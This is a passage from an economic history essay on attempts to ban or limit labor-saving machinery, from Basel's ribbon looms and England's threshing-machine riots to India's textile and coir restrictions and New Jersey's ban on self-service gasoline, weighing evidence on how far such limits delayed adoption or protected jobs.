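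Weavers left anyway. Hans Peter Thommen, whose ribbon business the council had shut down, took a group of weavers to Potsdam in 1731 at the invitation of a Prussian official. Others went to Marseille and Nîmes. The most successful was Marx von Känel, whom the Basel authorities jailed for working for a ribbon firm in another Swiss town. He escaped, and in 1762 Empress Maria Theresa granted him the right to open a factory near Vienna. Whole families of weavers followed him there without permission. The factory nearly went bankrupt in 1769, partly because Basel's ribbons were still cheaper. His successors rescued it, and by 1800 silk-ribbon weaving was Vienna's most important trade.

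Vienna's industry therefore took off about a century after Basel's, but the ban probably explains little of that gap. Von Känel had the looms and the skilled weavers, yet a city with established merchants and cheaper production still undercut him. The export ban was evaded within ten years, and Basel's lead lasted much longer.

Britain's laws were broader. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, explained that a 1750 act made it a crime to recruit skilled workers in textiles, metals, clockmaking and other trades for jobs abroad. Four more acts between 1774 and 1786 banned exporting machines and tools for the cotton, steel and iron industries, along with their parts, models and plans. According to The Gazette, half of each penalty went to whoever brought the case. British firms were still free to use the machines, since the laws were meant to keep foreigners from using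 them and protect the exports that employed British workers.

Skilled workers could carry machine designs abroad in their memory. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machinery in Rhode Island from memory. Parliament stopped restricting the emigration of skilled workers in 1824 but kept the restrictions on machinery until 1843, which gave foreign buyers a reason to hire the people who built the machines. In an 1826 Commons debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*), a speaker said that great numbers of workmen had agreed to go to France and other countries to make machines that foreigners would otherwise have bought from Britain. He was arguing for repeal and had reason to exaggerate.

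There is firm evidence that people evaded these laws, but very little evidence of how long the laws delayed adoption. Continental and American cotton mills lagged behind Britain's, but wars, wages and fuel prices would have caused some lag regardless of the laws.

### Did guilds block machines?

The Basel ribbon weavers and the Augsburg trimmings makers were organized in guilds, associations of master craftsmen with legal control over a trade. Historians disagree about whether guilds typically opposed new technology. Mokyr sees them as among the main bodies through which craftsmen defended old methods, while Epstein argues that their reputation for doing so is mostly undeserved.

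In Epstein's account, guilds existed mainly to make apprenticeship work. A master lost money on a new apprentice and recovered it later, when the trained apprentice worked for less than the market wage. Without a guild to punish apprentices who left early and masters who poached them, few masters would have trained anyone. Guilds therefore favored methods that rewarded skill and saved capital, and disliked machines that let owners replace skilled workers with unskilled ones. So Epstein would expect guild members to oppose the ribbon loom.

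He doubts that guilds usually could have stopped it. Guilds had few inspectors. In seventeenth-century London, a city approaching half a million people, the coopers' guild visited at most 30 workshops every three months. In Vienna in 1736, fewer than a third of the city's 10,000 or so master artisans belonged to a guild. Guilds were also divided, since richer masters often wanted machines that poorer ones feared. In London, wholesalers and master weavers brought in ribbon looms despite opposition from small masters and journeymen in their own company.

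Some machines that guilds refused also worked poorly. Makers of fine cloth in the thirteenth century resisted the fulling mill, which pounded woven cloth to thicken it, because early mills damaged their fabric. They accepted the mill once it improved. Governments blocked machines too. In 1728 French state inspectors destroyed new cloth-finishing machinery that craftsmen in Languedoc had devised.

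Epstein adds that crafts innovated on their own, and cites an estimate that labor productivity in fine woollens rose by about 240 percent between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth. That is only about a third of a percent a year, which is compatible with a good deal of obstruction.

In *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, Sheilagh Ogilvie (2004) objects that much of the evidence used to defend guilds comes from guild rules and scattered examples in other historians' work. She used the accounts of one weavers' guild from 1598 to 1760, along with merchants' books and court minutes from the same part of Württemberg, in southwest Germany. In three of the region's guild charters, only 12 to 35 percent of the articles concerned quality, and the usual fine for bad cloth was about two days' earnings. These findings count against the common defense that guilds guaranteed quality.

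The part of Württemberg that Ogilvie studied also matters for the question of relocation. Country people there began weaving light worsted cloth in the 1560s, when anyone could join in. By 1589 established weavers had obtained a charter reserving the work for guild masters. In 1650 a group of 22 merchants and dyers won the exclusive right to buy and export the cloth. The guild covered the countryside as well as the towns, so merchants couldn't escape it by moving work to the villages. Textile historians often assume that merchants escaped guilds this way, as Basel's merchants had done since about 1600. The Württemberg industry lasted for 250 years, but Ogilvie describes it as slow-growing, technologically backward and badly paid. It may have survived because its weavers accepted such low earnings that rivals had trouble undercutting them.

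Ulrich Pfister (2008), in *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, examines the ribbon loom. He accepts that guilds opposed new technology in some circumstances but thinks historians generalize too readily from those cases. Many of them point out that guilds disappeared at about the time factories arrived. Pfister replies that Continental governments abolished guilds mostly for political reasons, and that a pattern across whole countries can't show what any single guild did.

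Much of this disagreement is about scale. Epstein remarks that what one guild refused, another was likely to adopt. This is a good reason to think that guilds did not hold back Europe as a whole, but it describes relocation, which did little to help the town whose guild refused. There is firm evidence that some guilds obtained restrictions on machines, but how often they did so and how much the restrictions cost are still unsettled.

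Basel also had a guild that won, the silk dyers, who fought for decades to stop ribbon manufacturers from dyeing their own thread. The manufacturers complained that the dyers couldn't produce fashionable colors, and sent much of their thread to Zurich, Bern, northern Italy and Holland. In 1745 the council gave the dyers what they wanted. It later let each master hire more workers and gave the manufacturers a say in prices, and the complaints stopped. Having thread dyed locally saved time and freight, and the dyers seem to have improved enough to keep that advantage.

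### Gig mills and the woollen trade

Parliament banned the gig mill in England around 1550, under Edward VI, and the ban stayed on the books for two and a half centuries. The machine raised the fluffy surface of woollen cloth with rollers covered in teasels (prickly plant heads), which men had previously done by hand. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* notes that London clothworkers were complaining about gig mills again under Charles I, and that manufacturers in Gloucestershire had been using similar machines for some time before 1802. Nobody was sure whether these were the same machines Parliament had banned, which gave their owners an excuse for using them.

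Around 1802 manufacturers in neighboring Wiltshire introduced the gig mill. Workers rioted and asked Parliament to enforce the old statute. The committee that reported in 1806 was mainly interested in whether the machine damaged the cloth. Once its members were satisfied that the mill worked at least as well as hand labor, they refused to support enforcement, and Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809.

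The statute did not protect these jobs in Gloucestershire, where there is good evidence of evasion. In Wiltshire, the riots protected them more than the law had. Gig mills did not return there until after 1815, a delay of perhaps fifteen years.

Mokyr's example of successful resistance that destroyed an industry comes from the west of England, where Wiltshire and its neighbors later lost most of the woollen trade to Yorkshire. The riots may not have been the cause, since Gloucestershire had used gig mills throughout and also declined. Yorkshire may not have been ahead in gig finishing when Wiltshire fought it. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 couldn't withstand the process, as western cloth could. He was advertising his own improvements, so he may have exaggerated.

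Yorkshire's workers resisted too. Benjamin Gott and other Leeds employers needed fewer men after they brought in shearing frames, which trimmed the raised surface of the cloth mechanically. In 1812 Luddites, organized machine-breakers, attacked the frames across the county. Resistance probably hurt the western counties somewhat, but Yorkshire would likely have overtaken them anyway.

### The Lancashire riots

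Crowds also attacked early spinning machines in Lancashire. Around 1768 a crowd drove James Hargreaves, inventor of the spinning jenny, out of the Blackburn area, and he moved to Nottingham. The Peel family left after crowds twice wrecked their factory at Brookside, the second time in 1779, according to Cottontown's local history *Social Unrest*.

Owners of older machines sometimes instigated attacks on newer ones. The jenny was a hand-driven machine on which one person could spin many threads. Owners of large jennies made good money from warp thread until larger, water-powered machines undercut them in the 1770s. James Ogden, a Manchester writer, described their reaction in 1783, in a text republished in 2017 as *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry*. One owner complained in an alehouse, and the drinkers resolved to destroy the new machines. In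 the 1779 riots around Blackburn, the crowd spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer. The rioters were defending one labor-displacing technology, which suited a cottage, against another that needed a factory.

After these riots, Lancashire's magistrates resolved, as later historians quote them, that the machines had caused the disorder but had greatly benefited the country. They argued that wrecking the machines, or banning them by act of Parliament, would only move them to another country and harm British trade. This is a very early statement of the relocation argument, made by men who wanted to restore order and protect property. Their prediction was never tested, because Parliament never banned the machines.

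The moves that did happen were over short distances. Hargreaves and the Peels went to the English Midlands, and Lancashire still became the center of the world's cotton industry. Once the authorities protected the mills, owners had no lasting reason to stay away. In 1826, crowds in east Lancashire smashed about 1,000 power looms, and manufacturers soon installed new ones. Leicester is a partial exception, because mechanized worsted spinning stayed away for about a generation after a riot there in 1787. A riot can keep machines out, as a ban would, if investors expect another riot.

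### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing, the beating of grain to separate it from its husks, gave English farm laborers up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought many more of them after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine increased output per worker fivefold, and a water-powered one tenfold. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began destroying the machines. The riots, named after Captain Swing, the mythical signatory of threatening letters to farmers, spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

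Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, examined whether threshing machines caused the riots, using evidence on 9,674 parishes. No census of the machines existed, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale. They added machines listed in official surveys of farming. Parishes with a recorded machine had a 26.1 percent chance of a riot, compared with 13.6 percent for other parishes.

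Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore also used soil type to estimate that effect. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and farms on heavy clay tended to grow other grains. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, these differences imply about 6.4 extra riots per machine (0.218 ÷ 0.034).

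The estimate of 6.4 is sixteen times the figure from simply comparing parishes, which is about 0.4. One reason is that newspapers missed most machines. Only about 5 percent of parishes have one on record, so each recorded machine stands for many others. Another is that wheat districts may have differed in ways that made riots more likely. This is less worrying because an earlier version of the paper found no link between soil and unrest before 1830. The machines very probably caused riots, but the figure of 6.4 is much less reliable.

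The machines also seem to have left people without work. According to the earlier version of the article, unemployment was about 5.5 points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was 2.1 points larger where machines had arrived. The published article instead gives winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, but those numbers look like the seasonal gaps, since its own data put average winter unemployment at 12.8 percent.

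The same earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised 2019) reports that the areas with the worst riots adopted fewer labor-saving machines after 1832 and had lower patenting rates for decades. The abstract of the published article leaves this finding out, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it fits other historians' finding that threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in anything like their earlier numbers for at least a generation.

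The threshing machine is the best case before 1900 of resistance causing a long delay, even though the government crushed the riots and never banned the machine. Three things probably helped. First, farms can't move. Second, threshing is a small part of the cost of growing wheat, so a region that threshed by hand was hard to undercut. If threshing made up 5 percent of the price of wheat, a machine that halved its cost would cut the price by only 2.5 percent. Third, under the Poor Laws each parish had to support its own poor, mostly from a tax on local property, so a farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine might have paid for their upkeep through the tax. Many southern farmers probably gained too little from the machine to risk having their barns burned.

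Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, presumably because displaced workers could find other jobs there. In a summary for LSE's business blog, Caprettini and Voth conclude that governments should consider safety nets and alternative employment instead of slowing the adoption of technology. Their evidence supports considering safety nets and alternative employment. Their advice against slowing adoption is more of a guess, because they did not measure whether laborers were better off in places without the machines.

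### Hand-spinning, where nobody imposed a ban

Spinning machines are the largest case of a technology that spread with only brief resistance. Ben Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, that about 700,000 people in Britain, 8 percent of the population, spun yarn by hand around 1770. Nearly all of them were women. They could fit spinning around other work, and it was often the only paid work in seasons when farms needed no one. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. A 1780 pamphlet proposed taxing the machines, perhaps the first proposal for an automation tax.

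Since Britain kept no unemployment statistics, Schneider compared descriptions of local work at different dates. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In the 1830s a royal commission on the Poor Laws received 1,563 replies to questions it sent to parishes. Of these, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent reported seasonal work (the two groups overlap), and 14 percent reported none. Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40 percent had spinning around 1770, and only one reported little or irregular work. By the 1830s none had spinning, and half reported little or irregular work.

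The new factories created few jobs to replace these. In 1851 they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

Schneider's evidence that hand spinning disappeared is very strong. His evidence linking this to women's unemployment is convincing but less exact. By the 1830s, rural England also had a growing population and was losing common land to enclosure, so some parishes would have reported less work for women even without the machines. He has no similar region without spinning machines to use as a comparison.

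A ban would probably not have saved these jobs, because yarn is light and easy to ship and British cloth had to compete abroad. A tax that slowed the change might have done less harm, but the change already took about sixty years, far longer than the slow path in Levy Yeyati's model. Many places still had no replacement work at the end.

### The silk mills of Nanhai

China offers a late example. In 1873 Chen Qiyuan, a merchant who had made his money in Annam, now part of Vietnam, opened south China's first modern silk-reeling mill, which unwound thread from silkworm cocoons, in his native county of Nanhai near Guangzhou. Local silk weavers rioted in 1881. The mill competed with them for cocoons, though it did not weave cloth, according to the bookseller Decitre's description of the biography *Chen Qiyuan*. The usual definition of a labor-displacing technology misses this kind of job loss,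 in which workers can lose their livelihoods because a machine in another trade raises the price of their materials.

Many accounts add that the county magistrate then ordered the mills to close and that Chen moved his to Portuguese-ruled Macau, about 100 kilometers away, before returning a few years later. If so, this would be a clear case of an official ban that relocated a business and did not last. But the closure and the move are less well documented than the riot, so the case is weak evidence for either claim. It is clearer that silk-reeling mills later spread across the Pearl River Delta, so whatever the magistrate did in 1881 delayed the industry there by a few years at most.

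## What did India's limits on labor-saving machinery do?

For about four decades after independence in 1947, Indian governments limited machinery in weaving and many other industries to protect jobs. They also kept out most foreign consumer goods, so a cloth maker could not escape the rules by moving abroad and selling back to India. Much of India's weaving industry did something similar to the firm in the ribbon example, which hid its loom at home when it faced both a loom ban and an import ban. The coconut-fiber industry could cross a state border, because Kerala restricted the machines and neighboring Tamil Nadu did not.

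### Mills, powerlooms and handlooms

India weaves cloth in large factories called mills, in powerloom workshops, which may be a shed with a few electric looms, and on handlooms, mostly in people's homes. The government wanted to protect the handloom weavers and saw the mills as the threat.

India's main rule, introduced in 1956, froze the mills' weaving capacity, and for the next three decades they had roughly 200,000 looms regardless of demand. Mills also paid excise duty on their cloth, while workshops with only a few looms paid little or none. From 1950 the government reserved some kinds of cloth for handlooms, including certain saris and dhotis (a man's wrapped garment). Under a 1985 act the list ran to 22 articles, which the government cut to 11 in 1996. Mills also had to make some cheap "controlled" cloth for poorer buyers and supply part of their yarn in hanks, the loose coils that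 handloom weavers use.

These rules left an opening for small powerloom workshops. The mills couldn't add looms, and handloom cloth was expensive to make, so someone else had to meet the growing demand. A workshop with four powered looms was too small for the cap or the tax to apply. The reservation list did apply, but inspectors would have had to visit hundreds of thousands of workshops to enforce it.

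*State of Fabric Producing Units in India* (Bedi and Verma, 2011) shows that a family that could afford a powerloom had a strong financial incentive to buy one, regardless of the list. Bedi and Verma surveyed weaving units in 2008–09 and applied the results to national counts for 2005–06. A household workshop with one loom and 1.5 workers wove about 2,500 square meters a year by hand, and 14,136 with power. Powerloom cloth added less value per square meter (7.42 rupees against 9.80), but the workshop's total value added was still about 105,000 rupees a year, compared with 24,500 by hand.

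In July 1985 the opposition politician Madhu Dandavate told the lower house that mill owners were also using powerlooms, by giving yarn to powerloom workshops and stamping the finished cloth as their own. He also complained, in Parliament of India's *Discussion Re* (1985), that the government was asking owners of illegal powerlooms only to register them, which he compared to a population policy that consists of registering births. He was attacking the government's new textile policy, announced that June, which removed the limits on the capacity of mills and powerlooms and left controlled cloth to the handlooms.

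By then the limits had already had most of their effect. Mills wove about four fifths of India's cotton cloth in 1950–51, but by the mid-2000s they wove about 3 percent of all cloth, according to official statistics. A 1982 strike by around a quarter of a million Bombay mill workers also contributed to the decline, and many of their mills never fully recovered. But the mills were in a poor position to survive a long strike because they had been unable to expand for thirty years and paid taxes their rivals avoided.

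Handlooms did not take the mills' place. Bedi and Verma's estimates for cotton and synthetic cloth in 2005–06 compare all powered production, including mills and knitting, with all production by hand:

| | With power | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.62 million | 2.21 million |
| Looms and knitting machines | 1.55 million | 1.68 million |
| Cloth (square meters) | 39.9 billion | 3.5 billion |
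| Cloth per worker (square meters) | 24,700 | 1,600 |

Hand production thus accounted for 58 percent of the workers and 8 percent of the cloth. The official figure for handloom cloth that year was 6.1 billion square meters, nearly twice Bedi and Verma's 3.1 billion, which excludes hand knitting. The official method infers output from deliveries of hank yarn, but much of that yarn went to powerlooms. The yarn rule, which was meant to keep handlooms supplied, therefore also supplied the powerlooms that competed with them.

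Bedi and Verma think the size limits also led owners to hide how large their workshops were to avoid regulation. They found that units making 38 percent of power-made cloth were large enough to count as factories but appeared in the official survey of informal businesses.

It is hard to say exactly what happened to jobs, because the counts cover different things. Dandavate put 1.3 million workers in mills, 3.2 million in powerlooms and 7.5 million in handlooms in 1985, probably counting many part-time workers and helpers. The government's handloom censuses, a better guide to the trend, counted about 6.7 million weavers and allied workers in 1987–88, 6.5 million in 1995 and 4.3 million in 2009–10. The latest, for 2019–20, counted 3.5 million, 72 percent of them women, according to *Manufacturing of Textiles and Cotton Ginning*, a study by NCAER, an Indian economic research council.

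Handloom jobs declined slowly, and nearly half had gone after three decades. Protection may have slowed the decline before 1985, when the mills might otherwise have taken the market quickly. A committee that Dandavate cited estimated that one powerloom displaced six handlooms, which is close to the ratio in Bedi and Verma's household workshops. The government stopped mills from adding looms but let powerlooms multiply, so it allowed about as much displacement per loom as mills would have caused, but by different owners. I would guess that low wages and a lack of other work for rural women did more than reservation to keep handlooms going.

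The mill jobs mostly moved, as weaving went to powerloom towns such as Bhiwandi, outside Bombay, where workers had weaker legal protection and usually no union. The limits also delayed the adoption of better machines. Bedi and Verma point out that Indian spinning, which large firms dominate, modernized in the 1990s after the government cut import duties on machinery and loosened restrictions on trade in cotton and yarn. Weaving lagged, which they blame on taxes, labor laws and other rules that favored small units.

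### Kerala's coir

Coir is the coarse fiber of the coconut husk, used to make rope and matting. In Kerala, on India's southwest coast, workers traditionally soaked the husks in the backwaters for months, then beat them by hand to free the fiber. Most of the beaters were women. In the 1960s and early 1970s, small firms began to install locally made machines to beat the husks.

A state committee calculated how husk-beating machines affected jobs, and its figures appear in extracts of a later court judgment published by Tax Management India (1974). Beating 12,000 husks by hand took 120 workers a day. With one machine, it took 10 workers, plus 30 to skin the husks first, so each machine displaced 80 workers. The committee reported in 1971 that Kerala should not encourage the machines until it had other jobs to offer.

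Kerala did impose a formal ban, though writers on the industry often mention only union resistance. On July 26, 1973, the state government used emergency powers from the 1971 war with Pakistan to prohibit extracting coconut fiber by machine in three southern districts, Trivandrum, Quilon and Alleppey. The order's stated purpose was to keep husks available at fair prices for hand producers, since the machines used so many that they had driven up the price. But the Indian government's minister told parliament the following March that Kerala had acted because the machines would put about 100,000 people out of work, according to Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1974). It is therefore reasonable to treat the order as a ban meant to protect jobs.

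The minister's figure looks high. At 80 jobs each, the 283 machines he counted would have displaced about 23,000 people working full days. Longer shifts, part-time beaters or several machines per unit could explain some of the difference.

The ban was binding. The owners had each spent 22,000 to 35,000 rupees on their installations, and most had taken loans from a government scheme that encouraged the investment. They sued, but Chief Justice Ray (1974) upheld the ban that September in *M. A. Rasheed And Ors vs The State Of Kerala*. The owners had objected that the ban exempted the state's other eight districts, which had about 130 of its 414 mechanized units. The court accepted the government's answer that machines there had not made husks scarce.

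A. K. Gopalan, a communist member of parliament from Kerala, had already warned in the 1974 debate that the machines would go to other districts if only three banned them, and he asked for a statewide ban. The minister conceded in the same debate that the ban had perhaps reduced production and with it employment.

The ban's end date is less clear. The wartime emergency ended in March 1977, and the law behind the order was due to expire six months later. Unless the state reissued the order under another law, it lasted a little over four years. Resistance lasted much longer. In November 1982 the central government was still considering whether to allow more machines in mat making, and it told Parliament that it was keeping the effect on jobs in view (Parliament of India, 1982). Decades later, Kerala's chief minister, Oommen Chandy, said at a trade fair that the state had at first taken a negative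 attitude to mechanization, The Hindu reported.

Tamil Nadu, across the mountains to the east, mechanized. The member of parliament for Pollachi, a coconut-growing district there, said around 2010 that the state had 1,200 mechanized coir units, 500 of them in Pollachi. The MP said they had exported 20,000 tonnes of fiber in a year and indirectly provided work for 200,000 people. The jobs figure is probably too high, because the MP was arguing against a ban on fiber exports. Records of the Parliament of India show that Kerala demanded the ban. It wanted to stop Tamil Nadu from selling fiber to China because its own spinners had come to need it.

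In July 2026 Kerala Kaumudi's *Kerala Coir industry crisis* reported that exporters in Alappuzha (formerly Alleppey) had abandoned more than 1,000 tonnes of orders in a month after the price of coir and fiber from Tamil Nadu jumped. Many of Alappuzha's larger producers have moved some or all of their work to Tamil Nadu, while co-operatives and small units have stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

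How much of this did the resistance to machines cause? Wages are the main rival explanation. An opinion piece published by CPPR, a think tank in Kerala that favors free markets, puts the cost of a coir factory worker at 810 rupees a day in Kerala and 368 in Tamil Nadu. The gap is large, but it doesn't replace the argument about machines. If we combine those wages with the 1971 committee's labor requirements, the labor to process 12,000 husks costs:

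| | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 97,200 rupees | 32,400 rupees |
| Tamil Nadu | 44,200 rupees | 14,700 rupees |

This comparison is only an illustration, because it leaves out the cost of the machine and mixes figures from different decades. But it suggests that machines cut labor costs by two thirds in either state, and that lower wages cut them by a bit more than half. Kerala had more to gain from the machines than Tamil Nadu did because its labor was more expensive. Labor costs are highest in a state that has high wages and also refuses machines.

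Husk supply is a stronger objection. Kerala was short of husks before the ban, according to the ban's own text. Tamil Nadu's units also use dry brown husks that people used to throw away, which make a coarser fiber than the pale kind Kerala gets by soaking green husks. Some of Tamil Nadu's industry was therefore new business, much of it for Chinese buyers, rather than business Kerala had lost. But Chandy also said that Kerala had failed to make good use of the husks it did have, and machines that can process scattered husks help a state do that.

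Competition from plastic explains why the world buys less coir rope, but it can't explain why Kerala has to buy its fiber from Tamil Nadu. An officer of India's Coir Board blamed plastic and other synthetic products for the industry's troubles, according to India Environment Portal's *Rise of a fabric*. Sri Lanka faced the same competition, but according to the same article, it modernized and went on to offer better coir on the world market.

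I think the ban mattered less than the decades of resistance around it. It covered three districts for four years, which is too short to move an industry, though it did show investors what would happen to a machine in Kerala. It probably kept tens of thousands of women in work for a few years. The fiber work then went to Tamil Nadu, where machines did most of it, so most of the women's husk-beating jobs disappeared and a smaller number of machine jobs replaced them there. Spinners and mat makers lost work too, partly because their raw material had become scarce and expensive. Mat makers also faced competition from machines. The minister told the Parliament of India in 1974 that the government had decided in 1961 to mechanize a third of coir matting production, and three mechanized factories had opened since. In a 1972 debate, an MP cited a figure of 700,000 direct coir workers in Kerala (Parliament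 of India, 1972). Recent estimates range from 200,000 to 375,000.

Kerala has since reversed its position. Business Standard reported that by 2015 the state had set up a company to build coir machinery and was helping co-operatives mechanize, and that the state coir corporation's sales had doubled in about three years.

### Products reserved for small firms

India's broadest limit on machinery applied to the total cost of a firm's equipment rather than to particular machines. Starting in 1967, the government reserved a list of manufactured products for small firms, on the theory that small firms use more labor. The list grew from 47 items to more than 1,000 by 1996, and even an official committee called the choices arbitrary. A firm counted as small if it had spent less than a set amount on plant and machinery, which was 10 million rupees for most of the period covered here. A small firm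 making a reserved product could hire any number of workers, but it had to stop making the product if its spending on machinery passed the limit. Large firms already in the market could stay, but their output was frozen. Other large firms could enter only if they promised to export most of what they made.

The government began taking products off the list in 1997, sped up after 2002 and removed the last in 2015. Economists can compare the products because they came off the list in different years.

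*In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) uses a government survey of about 30,000 formal factories a year from 2000 to 2007 to study what happened when products came off the reserved list. At the start, 26 percent of the factories made at least one reserved product. The study compares how a factory changed when its product came off the list with how other factories changed over the same years. Fixed differences between the two groups don't bias this comparison, but it would be biased if the government had freed products that were already growing. Martin and colleagues found no sign of such a trend beforehand. They also assigned fake removal dates to random products 100 times, and four of those runs showed a statistically significant effect on employment, about as many as chance would produce.

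Across all the affected factories, average employment hardly changed when a product came off the list, because cuts at some factories offset growth at others. Small factories that had been making the product under protection cut employment by nearly 6 percent. Factories above the machinery limit that newly entered the market raised employment by about 13 percent, and large ones already there, freed from their output cap, raised it by about 4 percent. Investment rose most among old producers with 9 to 10 million rupees of machinery, just under the limit, which had evidently been holding back.

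To find the net effect, the study measured the share of factory jobs in each of 339 districts in 2000 that were in products later taken off the list. The average share was 7.6 percent. Each additional percentage point was associated with about 0.785 percent more factory employment by 2007, so the average district gained about 6 percent (0.785 × 7.6). This agrees with an earlier simulation by other economists, which predicted that ending the reservations would raise manufacturing output per worker by nearly 7 percent.

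I find this convincing as evidence that the reservations cost jobs in formal factories. I'm less sure about total employment, for two reasons.

First, some of the gain may have come from neighboring districts. Output grew more slowly in districts whose neighbors were more exposed, which Martin and colleagues interpret as a sign that workers and business moved toward the districts that gained most. They control for this, but the gains they estimate for districts still don't measure the gain for the whole country.

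The second is informal manufacturing, the tiny unregistered workshops that employ several times as many Indians as formal factories do. The study reports no statistically significant effect there, but the estimate is negative and imprecise (−0.608, with a standard error of 0.451). In a district where 5 percent of factory jobs lost their protection, the estimates imply about 4 percent more formal jobs and 3 percent fewer informal ones. Because there were so many more informal jobs to begin with, the total could have fallen, though the true informal effect could also be zero. Martin and colleagues suggest that workers may have shifted from informal to formal jobs, which usually pay better, and that would be a good outcome even with no increase in the total. The data can't distinguish these cases.

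Either way, the reservations didn't create the extra factory work their supporters hoped to get by holding back capital. They kept some jobs in small, old firms and prevented others in firms that would have grown. When larger firms could buy machines freely, they hired more people. This is the mechanism in the standard theory of automation, where growth in output can outweigh the labor each machine saves. Here it seems to have worked more through firm size than through any particular machine.

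### Computers in the banks

India's bank clerks negotiated limits on labor-saving machinery instead of asking the government to impose them. They had strong bargaining power because a few national unions represented nearly all of them and the banks faced little competition. The state had nationalized most of the big banks in 1969 and 1980, and the central bank licensed no new private banks for more than two decades, so customers who disliked a slow branch had few alternatives.

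The unions had opposed office computers since the 1960s. In September 1983 they signed a settlement with the Indian Banks' Association, which bargains for the banks, allowing accounting machines and computers in limited numbers. A second settlement in 1987 allowed more, and a third, in October 1993, opened the way to computerizing branches generally. The tight limits held for about ten years and were loosened in steps by agreement, whereas limits in the other cases here mostly ended in repeal, evasion or the loss of the industry. This gradual loosening resembles the rising cap that does best in Levy Yeyati's model of retraining.

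Banks were slow to computerize even after 1993. In the late 1990s the government's anti-corruption commission was still ordering public-sector banks to computerize at least 70 percent of their business by the start of 2001. The unions' share of the blame for the delay is uncertain, because state-owned banks also had little competition and so little reason to hurry, and telephone lines in much of India were poor.

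The clerks kept their jobs during those ten years, partly because of the settlements and partly because the government was making the banks open thousands of rural branches that needed staff. The pressure came later, as new private banks opened from 1994 with computers from the start. In 2000–01, more than 100,000 employees of public-sector banks, roughly one in nine, left under a voluntary retirement program. Many were near the end of their careers, and they received a payment, while the women who beat coconut husks in Kerala received nothing comparable.

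## Do bans hold when the work cannot move?

A ban on self-service gas pumps can't send the work to another country, because drivers have to buy gasoline where their cars are. The same is true of a ban on driverless taxis. Gas stations are also easy to inspect, so if any ban meant to protect jobs can hold, this one should, and New Jersey's has. Housebuilding and port work can sometimes move, because builders can buy factory-made parts and ships can use another port.

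### Self-service pumps in New Jersey and Oregon

At self-service pumps, customers do the attendant's work without pay, so a station needs fewer employees to sell the same amount of gasoline.

New Jersey's legislature banned self-service gas in 1949. The statute, as CBS News quotes it, cites the "fire hazards directly associated with dispensing fuel". Gas stations were fighting a price war at the time, according to Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*, so some owners probably also wanted to keep out cheaper competitors. Jobs later became the leading argument. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) lists job protection and better service as the main reasons for keeping the ban, and puts the number of attendants at about 7,000.

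Oregon followed in 1951, according to Basker, Foster and Klimek's *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) dates Oregon's law about a decade after New Jersey's, but the 1951 date is probably right because Basker and colleagues tracked the bans for their research.

For about twenty years neither ban had much effect, because self-service was still rare. A Los Angeles station offered it in 1947, but only 1 percent of American stations did in 1969. Then two oil shocks made drivers more eager to save a few cents a gallon. The share of stations with some self-service pumps rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 80 percent in 1997.

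Most state bans on self-service gasoline ended even though the work could not move to another state. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, count 23 states that barred self-service in 1968. By 1992, only New Jersey and Oregon still did.

Bans on self-service gasoline worked where they survived. Basker and colleagues found that from 1977 to 1992, about 70 percent of pumps were self-service in places without a ban and under 5 percent in places with one. Those few may reflect reporting errors or exempt stations that serve private fleets. In 2026, New Jersey's adoption of self-service is still roughly where the country's was in the early 1970s, a lag of more than fifty years.

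Oregon's ban ended in stages. From January 2018, stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people could offer self-service. In 2023 the legislature extended this to the whole state, but in the more populous counties it replaced the ban with a staffing requirement. Stations there can make only half their pumps self-service and must staff the rest.

New Jersey is now the only state that bans self-service gas. A repeal bill has been before its legislature since January 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act* (2026). The Assembly speaker, Craig Coughlin, has said that no such bill will come to a vote while he is speaker, because it would eliminate thousands of jobs. About 64 percent of voters polled in 2026 supported the ban, according to Antonelli's *Fugheddaboudit!* (2026). In 2019, then-governor Phil Murphy said that trying to reverse it would be "political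 suicide", according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*. The ban has lasted partly because many of the people who pay for it like having someone else fill the tank.

### How many jobs, and at what price?

Basker and colleagues estimated how many attendants a self-service station saves, using station-level data from four US retail censuses between 1977 and 1992. Assuming that a fill-up takes four minutes and 10.5 gallons, and that an attendant works 34 hours a week, they calculated that an attendant who never waited for a customer could pump 278,460 gallons a year. Real stations need more staff, so they compared employment at stations that sold different amounts through full-service and self-service pumps, controlling for convenience stores, repair shops, and fixed differences between stations. Because many stations rounded the gallons they reported,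 the researchers used the number of pumps of each kind to correct for the error.

Self-service takes about three quarters as much paid labor as full service, according to the preferred estimate. A station that sells 700,000 gallons a year needs four attendants with full service and three with self-service.

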